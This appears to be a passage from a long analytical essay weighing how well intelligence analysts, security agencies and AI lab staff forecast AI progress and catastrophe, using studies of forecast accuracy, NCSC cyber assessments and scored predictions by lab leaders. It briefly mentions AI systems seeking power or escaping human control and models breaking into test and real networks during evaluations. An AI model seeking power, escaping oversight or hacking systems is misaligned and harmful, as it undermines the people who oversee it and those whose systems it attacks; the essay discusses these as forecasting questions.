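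The best results come from Canada, where David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of the Canadian Intelligence Secretariat. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* gives the main result of what appears to be the same study: the forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, meaning that they did very well at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They called events likely when they could safely have called them very likely, and they were most cautious on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers.

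This is a strong record, and moving the analysts' probabilities further from 50% would improve it. But it covers only one division in one country, and some of the questions were fairly easy. No outsiders answered the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the analysts' accuracy came from classified information and how much from their knowledge of the Middle East.

American intelligence reports were much less accurate than the internal prediction market in Stastny and Lehner's 2018 study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. The study used 99 forecasts from 41 reports dated between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies who were among the most expert on its topic. Because the reports described likelihood in words, five experienced analysts read them and stated the probability that each forecast implied.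 The market covered the same questions. On average, its probabilities were 0.302 away from the truth, and the reports' were 0.416 away.

The market had newer information, because at least 13 days passed between a report and the posting of its questions. But the market's lead was largest when the delay was short, and it almost disappeared when the delay was more than 50 days. If newer information had been the main reason for the lead, it should have grown with the delay.

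Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, calculated Brier scores from the same data.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Internal prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own opinions before seeing the report | 0.194 |
| Reports, as the readers understood them | 0.252 |

Guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the reports, as these readers understood them, were useless as forecasts. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so guessing 18% every time would have scored roughly 0.15, better than anyone in the table. Nobody could have known the exact rate beforehand, but a forecaster who assumed that most dramatic possibilities in intelligence reports never happen would have been close. Where the reports implied a chance of around 70%, only a third of the events happened.

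Everyone in this study had a security clearance, including the market's traders, so the study measures how well agencies turn information into forecasts, not how much classified information improves them. Even among people with clearances, only a limited group could read all 41 reports, so the researchers had just five readers, with two or three for most questions.

Mandel thinks the study provides little evidence about the reports, because readers may have been reading their own views into them. Readers' own opinions had a correlation of 0.52 with their interpretations of the reports. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, reply that any two forecasts of the same events will be correlated, just as two people's forecasts of Toronto's temperature through the year would be. To correct for this, they compared readers' interpretations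 with other readers' opinions, which gave a correlation of 0.26, and with the readers' own opinions, which gave 0.43. On that basis they attribute about 12% of the variation in interpretations to readers' own views.

Their other reply is more persuasive. The analysts who wrote the reports may never have had a number in mind, and policymakers have to act on the words as they understand them. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more, so the reports gave them secret information without conveying a clear forecast.

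*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes a case in which vague wording may have had grave consequences. Before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, a military assessment gave the plan "a fair chance". Gray, the officer responsible for the phrase, expected people to understand it as "not too good". President Kennedy apparently thought it meant better odds than that, and Gray came to believe that the wording had contributed to the disaster. Kennedy had access to the secret plan and assessment, but he may still have had a worse idea of the odds than an outsider who had been told only the number Gray had in mind.

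Stastny and Lehner also asked their readers for a second personal forecast after they had read each report, which roughly tests whether access helps. The new forecast was more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance. Mandel's average for these second forecasts, 0.150, makes the improvement look larger. But the individual scores vary about as much as is mathematically possible, as if nearly every forecast had been either perfect or completely wrong. That may point to an error in the data, so the simple count seems safer.

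One result gives more support to the view that access to classified information improves forecasts. In 37 cases a reader's own estimate moved away from the report's forecast, and in 32 of those it became more accurate. One reader, for example, started at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and then dropped to 25%. The reports seem to have contained useful facts along with poor conclusions, although the readers had also seen more recent news by then.

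### Overconfidence among officials

Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tests the judgement of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending one of four military education programmes, in Canada, Norway, the United States and at the NATO Defense College. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about international affairs was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most classes more than 90% took part, so selection effects are much less of a worry than in surveys of AI experts.

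Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average squared error on the 90% answers was about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. All nineteen classes were overconfident, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were much less overconfident, and events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. The officials did about as badly as 775 people whom Friedman recruited online to take one of the same surveys.

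The survey results show that a career in national security doesn't by itself teach people how much to trust their own judgement. Most of the questions were about present facts, but the officials were similarly overconfident on those that asked for forecasts, and when they answered with words such as "likely". Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence, which suggests that they had received little feedback before. The officials answered quickly, without consulting classified files or asking colleagues to check a draft, so the results don't measure the value of classified information or the accuracy of official forecasts.

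Friedman's officials were overconfident, while the Canadian analysts were underconfident. Accountability may explain the difference, because the Canadian forecasts appeared in reports, for which analysts have to answer to managers and readers. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies constantly warn analysts about overconfidence and hardly ever about underconfidence, which may push them into hedging too much. Officials answering a survey had no such pressure. However, agencies' written estimates can be overconfident too. Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which Friedman summarises, found that the judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

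The difference matters to outsiders because they rarely read the analysts' reports and more often hear from officials who have. A minister can present as nearly certain an event that an analyst judged 70% likely.

### What a secret can reveal

Classified information improves forecasts most when someone already knows the answer and is hiding it. A government's leaders know whether they have ordered an attack, and the staff of a hidden weapons plant know that it exists. An intelligence agency that recruits one of these people, or reads their messages, can learn things that even a skilled forecaster could not reliably find in public sources.

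For example, before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence was calling the risk of an invasion "notable" from early December 2021, and later "very high", according to the Institute for Progress. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 50% or less until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv began, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

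The forecasters on Metaculus could read the American warnings but couldn't see the evidence behind them, and they evidently discounted the warnings. That was a mistake in this case, but judging how much trust such warnings deserve would require counting the false ones as well as the true ones. Without that count, one famous success is weak evidence of the agencies' general accuracy. It is better evidence that secret sources can reveal a state's plans.

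Even a perfect source in the Kremlin could not have revealed how the war would go, because nobody there knew. Plans can also change after an agency discovers them. Secrets therefore tend to help less with longer-range forecasts, because more of the outcome depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Nuclear proliferation may be a partial exception, because weapons programmes take years and leave traces. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that specialists had an advantage in long-range forecasts on this subject, but their knowledge of the subject could explain that advantage without any secrets.

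With a new technology, nobody may yet know the most important facts. A spy in a laboratory can copy only the results of experiments its staff have already run. For advanced AI, secret intelligence could reveal that a government is building a powerful system, how well it guards that system, or what it intends to do with it. But if the developers themselves don't know whether people could control a system far more capable than any in existence, an intelligence agency can't find out by spying on them.

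Classified information could likewise help with only some of Joe Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe. It could help forecasters judge whether governments and companies have strong reasons to build dangerous AI, and perhaps how governments would respond once it began to do damage. It could do little to show how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power. The superforecasters differed from Carlsmith most over whether the damage would grow until people permanently lost control, which depends partly on governments' preparations and partly on the behaviour of systems that don't exist. A national security insider may know more than other forecasters about the preparations, but has no obvious advantage in predicting how the systems would behave.

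## What security agencies know about AI and what outsiders can learn from them

Governments have private information on at least five subjects that bear on AI risk: the progress of foreign laboratories, the theft of models, attackers' use of AI, military programmes, and the results of official tests of new models. Outsiders occasionally learn a little about each.

In its yearly survey of threats, published in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that China aims to replace the United States as world leader by 2030. Newspaper readers could already have known this. More precise information, such as what an unreleased Chinese model can do, presumably stays in the classified briefings that the agencies offer policymakers. The agencies also wrote that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts,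 but they did not name the conflicts.

There is less public evidence that models have been stolen. Attackers have been getting cheap access to models through illegal resellers, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). A stolen copy of a model would matter more, because the thief could remove its safeguards. The thief and the victim might also both be unwilling to admit the theft.

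Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, hears about attacks from victims. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Victims often have reasons to tell a government agency more than they tell the press.

The UK AI Security Institute provides the best recent example of official testing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise, a test network with no planted flaws. One model broke in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

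### Spies and testers

The AI Security Institute is a testing body rather than an intelligence agency. It gets models from the companies that build them and runs experiments, so it may know how well a model can hack without knowing who plans to hack with it. Intelligence agencies collect what other people want to hide, through intercepted messages, human sources and the traces that attackers leave. They may learn that a foreign laboratory has a powerful model without ever being able to use it.

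Testers can also make new discoveries by running experiments that the company never tried. They may not know more than the public for long, though. The NCSC responded to the hacking result in a public post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so outsiders soon learned the main finding too.

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Such bodies have relied heavily on companies' cooperation, so they may not see everything a company is training.

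That could change if a government built advanced AI itself. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop at which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming such a system first appeared in the United States by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it and, if so, a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. Together these imply a chance of about 16% that national security insiders would control the first such system. This estimate is very uncertain, since the participants' average 90% interval for the first figure ran from 11% to 61%.

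### Scoring the NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC is unusual in publishing AI forecasts that use a defined probability scale, which makes it the best available test of how much official access helps forecasters. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out the scale British analysts use.

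| Term | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

"Unlikely" is easy to misread, because about three in ten of the events that well-calibrated analysts call unlikely will happen. Analysts may not always follow the scale themselves. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts express uncertainty in widely varying language, don't use some of the phrases on the official lists, and may use others differently from the way the lists recommend. The summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". Read literally, that means about a 30% chance of a fundamental change in those goals,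 which is probably more than the writer meant.

The first forecast, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered the next two years. The second, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. The table compares some of their judgements with what the NCSC reported in November 2026.

| Judgement | Probability implied | Position in November 2026 |
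| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years (2024) | 95% or more | "Marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but dated from September 2026 |
| AI will increase attacks by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones (2025) | 80% to 90% | Attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness |
| AI tools will give more states and criminals the means to break into systems (2025) | 80% to 90% | Attackers were pairing ready-made tools with cheap open models |
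| Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag or stay the same (2025) | 40% to 50% | No agreed measure |
| Someone will develop fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 (2025) | 25% to 35% | Automated tools in use, but with no new abilities |

The NCSC got the general direction right. It expected AI to make familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and in November it reported that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

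The timing is harder to judge. The 2024 forecast ran to January 2026, about eight months before the rise that the NCSC later reported. AI may well have increased attacks before then, but the NCSC had not specified how to measure an increase, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The evidence was still confusing in late 2026. On 3 November officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise. Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted attacks could increase sharply but still more slowly than the discovery of flaws.

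A later warning was more accurate about timing. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance of intelligence agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months (Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026)). Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that, in late September, attacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the record number of software fixes. The NCSC later said that AI-assisted attacks were already increasing by then. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which belongs to the alliance that gave the warning, so an independent count of attacks would be better evidence that the warning came true.

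Correctly predicting what almost everyone expects is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly", including one that insufficient security would give attackers more opportunity. Suppose the NCSC gave such an event a 97% chance and an informed outsider gave it 90%. If it happens, the evidence favours the NCSC's forecast by a ratio of only 1.08 (97/90).

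The judgement on fully automated attacks is a better test, because people could reasonably have disagreed about it. If an outsider had given such attacks a 60% chance and the NCSC 30%, the result would favour the outsider by 2 to 1 if the attacks happened and the NCSC by 1.75 to 1 if they didn't. The deadline has not passed. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. These were not advanced attacks, but together with the AI Security Institute's test they make the "unlikely" judgement look worse than it did in 2025.

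The NCSC's 2024 forecast assumed no major breakthrough in transformative AI, and its 2025 forecast included the sentence "Technical surprise is likely." These caveats are honest, but they also make it harder to say that a forecast failed. In December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, a period that includes its own May 2025 assessment, was now probably out of date.

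In its newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the NCSC now considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. News coverage sometimes leaves out the agency's probabilities, as when the ABC News headline *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) changed "likely" to "will".

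Standards set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment require British analysts to explain how their key judgements differ from those in earlier published assessments. That should make it easier to follow their views over time. But no one has published a set of outside forecasts on the same questions, so readers can't tell from the NCSC's record how much its classified sources helped.

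### What officials have said about catastrophe

Official statements are much vaguer about whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity or escape human control than they are about cyber attacks, which are a fairly near and familiar danger.

The American threat assessment covers AI in little more than a page. The agencies wrote that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and that engineers need to reduce the risks of AI acting autonomously before it is widely used in defence and intelligence. They take the problem of control seriously enough to recommend precautions, but they don't indicate how likely people are to lose control.

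The agencies say the assessment mainly covers the next year, which could explain why it gives no probability of an AI catastrophe. But they look further ahead on missiles, projecting that the number able to threaten the United States will grow from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035. Missiles are easier to forecast because factories and test launches leave evidence, while nobody has agreed on what would count as early evidence of an AI catastrophe.

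Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, went further in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, published as *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein took the time frame to be two or three years, which would mean 2027 or 2028.

Buchanan's argument relies on trends that outsiders can also extend, although the interview's title makes it sound as if Buchanan was revealing a secret. When Klein asked why such an important technology had produced so few policies, Buchanan replied that it was consistent to "draw the lines on the graph", conclude that the technology was coming soon and still not have a detailed plan. Buchanan may have seen classified evidence that pointed the same way, but this argument doesn't depend on it. The forecast is also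 about what AI will be able to do, and it doesn't include a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

None of these statements includes a number to compare with the LEAP experts' estimate of a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. If an intelligence agency has made such an estimate, the public hasn't seen it.

### Chosen releases and silence

When officials publish an intelligence judgement, they usually want it to have an effect. In May 2025 the British minister Pat McFadden introduced the NCSC's forecast for 2027 by telling a cyber security conference, "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. Britain's Defence Intelligence posted President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter the week before Russian troops entered Ukraine. That plan was real, so a judgement released for a purpose can still be true, but outsiders see only the judgements that officials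 choose to release.

Selective release can weaken even an honest warning as evidence, and readers rarely know how many assessments an agency has withheld. Suppose an agency's analysts reach an alarming conclusion with probability 0.6 if a danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. A reader who sees their only assessment, an alarming one, should raise their probability of the danger from 5% to 9.5%. Now suppose that three teams write independent assessments and the agency publishes one only if it is alarming. The chance that at least one team is alarmed is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94 if the danger is real and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, so the published warning should raise the reader's probability from 5% to only 7%.

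Agencies also have budgets and policies to defend. In November the NCSC's warnings came with two new programmes, a £70 million centre for finding weaknesses in national infrastructure and a £60 million first phase of a network of defensive AI agents. In its annual review, the NCSC said defenders would keep a structural advantage over attackers if they invested and adopted AI with discipline. Six weeks earlier David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, had argued that AI was likely to help attackers more, at least in the short term. The two views are compatible, but someone who read only the review would come away less worried than someone who read only Chismon.

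An agency's omissions are even harder to interpret. The 2026 American assessment gave AI more prominence but left out disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Disinformation had not disappeared, so the omission probably reflects priorities or politics. In the foreword, the agencies credit President Trump with "sealing" the Mexican border, so politics does seem to affect the wording. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's strategic judgement but criticised its hedging on specific cyber operations already under way, where secret information might have helped readers most.

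When security agencies say nothing about AI catastrophe, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies have studied the danger and found it small, have hardly studied it, or are worried and have decided not to say so.

### Reading beliefs from actions

If officials won't give their estimates, their actions are only weak evidence of what they expect. A government that expected a catastrophe would surely spend money, restrict exports and set up new institutions, but governments also do all of these things for other reasons.

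The two NCSC programmes together cost £130 million. Malicious cyber activity already costs British organisations an estimated £14.7 billion a year, so the programmes would pay for themselves by preventing less than 1% of one year's losses. Officials could therefore approve them without considering the risk of human extinction.

Export controls on advanced chips are also ambiguous evidence of what a government privately fears. Buchanan defended them as a "robustly good thing" that could allow more time before powerful AI arrives. But the American agencies also describe chips as an economic and geopolitical priority, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* portrays the government under both Biden and Trump as an enabler that pushes American companies ahead in a race. Suppose a government is 90% likely to restrict chip exports if it privately fears a catastrophe, and 80% likely if it only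 wants to stay ahead of China. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that it feared a catastrophe should raise that to only 5.6% after seeing the controls. The suspension in June 2026 of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models is similarly ambiguous, because a government worried only about foreign misuse might do the same.

An action that went against the government's ordinary goals would be stronger evidence of private fear. Suppose the probability that a government would slow its own country's companies, with no gain over its rivals, is 0.3 if it privately fears catastrophe and 0.05 if it doesn't. Seeing it do so would raise the same 5% belief that it holds this fear to 24%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why it matters whether an action also serves the government's ordinary goals.

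Some people infer from how little governments have done that they don't understand advanced AI. One forum reader of the Buchanan interview argued that a government that really understood what AI companies were trying to build would take drastic action at once. Others replied that a government is too large and divided to know anything so complicated in a simple sense, and that the new administration had deliberately broken with the old one's thinking.

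Governments can also fail to act for ordinary reasons, even when many people inside them are worried. Participants in the workshop on government AI projects mentioned tight budgets, a preference for private enterprise and a lack of expertise inside government. They also thought AI might advance too quickly, and with too few attention-grabbing moments, for officials to react in time.

### The geopolitical half of the problem

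A defender of national security insiders can accept all this and still argue that the insiders know part of the problem best. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on whether states race each other, steal models, use AI in war and cooperate when something goes wrong. Insiders study those questions for a living and can sometimes read a rival's plans, so their views on them are worth hearing even if they don't understand machine learning better than its inventors.

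This is a good reason to consult them, although people who know geopolitics well can still make different forecasts. In the workshop, the policy experts gave a 40% chance of a government-led project and the professional forecasters gave 28%. Discussion barely changed either group's forecast, and nobody yet knows which was more accurate. The policy experts did not necessarily have access to classified information, so the result doesn't test whether such access improves forecasts.

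A forecaster also has to combine geopolitical knowledge with an estimate of the technical danger. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12% if the United States and China race to build advanced AI and 4% if they cooperate, and considers the two equally likely. The reader's overall estimate is then 8%. An insider who could prove that a race was certain would raise it by half, to 12%. But the 12% and the 4% depend heavily on how hard advanced AI is to control, and the people who build and test the models have better access to evidence about that than intelligence agencies do.

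## What frontier lab staff know early and how their forecasts have fared

Staff at the companies building the most capable models can see some evidence about AI before anyone else, and the earliest comes from small experiments. Before paying for an expensive training run, a company trains a series of smaller models with increasing amounts of computing power, measures how fast their errors fall, and uses the trend to predict how the larger model will perform. Researchers also find ways to get the same performance for less money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Council on Foreign Relations audience in March 2025 that a given level of ability was getting about four times cheaper each year. He said many of the discoveries behind such gains were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Staff who know these secrets can guess sooner than outsiders what the next model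 will be able to do.

Staff also know how their company plans to use its computing power. Outsiders can watch data centres going up, but they can't see what runs inside them, as staff on the right teams can. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) guesses that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but describes its uncertainty as extremely wide.

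Once a model works, staff use it themselves and form an impression of how useful it is, though impressions can mislead. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. In a randomised trial by METR, the testing organisation, open-source programmers took longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The settings and tools differed, so both results may be right, but only the trial measured speed directly.

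Companies also test models for dangerous abilities before release. Early in 2025, respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high that year, which it did. The main mistake seems to have been that many respondents doubted AI could give non-experts much help with such weapons, while the people running the tests were learning directly whether it could.

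### How long the lead lasts

Lab staff's lead matters for forecasting only until outsiders learn what they know, which can happen long before a product is released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025. Outsiders knew o3's headline scores from the announcement onward, so the staff's private lead was only the time before it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, so staff had the newer model for at most that long before the public did, unless Anthropic already had it when it released Opus 4.5. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading made this argument and guessed that the public now gets the best coding models about a month after staff, but admitted this was speculation. News about internal use can take longer to get out. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said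 in late January 2026 that AI had written all of Cherny's code for more than two months, Fortune (2026) reported. The model involved had been on sale for most of that time, so outsiders could have noticed the same change.

Lab staff seem to know about a finished model about one to three months before the public does, and possibly four. This estimate is based on very few cases, and companies may have held other models back for longer without outsiders knowing. Staff who know the plans for next year's training runs can see further ahead, but those plans sometimes change.

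How much lab staff gain from seeing models a few months early depends on how fast AI is improving. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the length of software tasks that AI can complete successfully half the time had been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months before mid-2024. At the faster rate, staff with a three-month lead see models that can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2 to the power of 3/4).

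Suppose a forecaster doesn't know which of the two rates will hold. After one year, tasks would be 8 times as long at the faster rate and 3.3 times as long at the slower one, a 2.4-fold difference. After four years, the difference would be about 35-fold. A 1.7-fold head start therefore helps a lot with a one-year forecast but only a little with a four-year one.

The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published its predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March its forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too low. Someone who had known in January what the public knew in March would have made a better forecast.

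### Leaders' and employees' forecasts

Lab leaders often talk about the future but seldom state a forecast precisely enough to score. The table lists some of the clearer forecasts, mostly from the transcript of Amodei's talk and from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of dated statements. Julian Schrittwieser is a researcher at Anthropic, and the other forecasts come from company leaders or official statements.

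| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Miss |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Miss |
| Amodei, same talk | "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it | March 2026 | True of some engineers, doubtful for Anthropic as a whole |
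| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic, 2025 | "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026" | Mid-2026 | Hit at 50% success, probable miss at 80% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Hit, but far too cautious |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met so far |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
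| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |

Amodei's forecast about code has had the most scrutiny. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets it generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and still counts it as a miss. Seven months after the forecast, AI was writing roughly half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared projects. The share was probably closer to 90% counting every throwaway script, but few listeners would have understood the forecast that way. Redwood Research expected the true figure to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the forecast, rather than the three to six months Amodei predicted.

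Later figures conflict. In January 2026 Cherny said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. By July, according to Wiblin, the company's figure was 80%. The two may count different things, but if the lower figure is right, AI was still writing less than 90% of the code 16 months after the forecast. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose author had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, concludes that Amodei's main error was putting it too simply.

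One miss like this should lower trust in Amodei's forecasts only modestly. Redwood Research reads the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so about a 35% chance of a miss. It thinks its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the miss a little over twice the probability. For example, a doubter who gave the miss a 77% chance would have given it 2.2 times the probability Amodei did (77/35).

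Amodei's later remarks matter more for the argument from access. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic, and moments later said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". He was describing the present, and as chief executive he could have asked for the exact number. Redwood Research advises giving little weight to such remarks in interviews and more to precise claims in a company's formal documents, which more people check.

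Schrittwieser's forecast did well. By July 2026 the best models could complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, by METR's usual standard of succeeding half the time. At an 80% success rate, which is closer to what an employer would want, the best published result in May was 3.1 hours. Schrittwieser didn't name a success rate, so the forecast can be judged right or wrong depending on which rate is used.

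Unlike Musk, OpenAI underestimated AI progress. It forecast very small discoveries for 2026, but AI's discoveries that year included a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI still came closer than most academics had. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, whose median estimate for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. OpenAI made its forecast about a year later, but a year's progress doesn't explain most of the gap of nearly three decades.

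### Which forecasts to count

Of the five forecasts in the table that can already be judged, two were right, two were wrong, and the verdict on the fifth depends on whose code is counted. A writer could make the labs seem to oversell by quoting only Musk and Amodei's 90% forecast, or seem careful, even timid, by quoting only Schrittwieser and OpenAI. Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic also depends on which forecasts were selected.

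Taylor found that most of the collected forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned of a selection effect because people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot to happen. The table has this bias, and a second one because it leaves out forecasts too vague to score. It also leaves out forecasts that only the company can check. For example, in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's efforts to build AI coding agents, but outsiders would need Meta's figures to score that forecast.

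Whether a person's forecast looks right can depend on which of their statements a critic picks. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". In March Anthropic told the US government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That same month Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take two years, three, or "maybe four", with 70% or 80% confidence. The last forecast could still come true in March 2029, more than a year after the other two deadlines had passed.

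Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's definition, which is at least demanding enough to test. The system must be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, with more skill than the most capable people. AI has met the condition about theorems, so the novels and the long tasks are the conditions to watch over the next few months.

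Scoring a complete list of forecasts is the best protection against cherry-picking. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten forecasts each year and grades them in the next edition. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The report grades itself, but readers can see the misses. A similar list for each lab leader would be far better evidence than any collection of quotations.

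### Former staff and *AI 2027*

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but their inside knowledge goes out of date. The best-known forecaster among them is Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and wrote the 2019 review of the Good Judgment Project. When introducing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland claimed that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had "held up well". The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 scenario that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping chip export controls more than a year before ChatGPT. AI-written propaganda has been less effective than the scenario predicted, as Kokotajlo agrees.

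This is an impressive record, but Kokotajlo wrote the scenario before joining OpenAI, so its successes are evidence for his judgement rather than for the value of working in a lab.

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, about a year after Kokotajlo had left. By then, any lead of a few months from inside knowledge had run out, though an understanding of how the companies make decisions would last longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists among the co-authors Eli Lifland, a superforecaster ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND, and Alexander, who writes the blog. The scenario's accuracy therefore reflects both lab experience and forecasting skill, with no way to separate the two.

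The authors graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning the same pace and 0.5 meaning half. For example, the leading AI company in the scenario was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so by this measure reality moved at about a third of the scenario's pace (2/6). But OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025 compared with $18 billion.

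To get an overall figure, the authors combined the results within each topic and then across topics. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians, and they settled on roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% for the mean to be 75%. The authors preferred the lower figure because they thought computing power mattered less than what AI could do with it.

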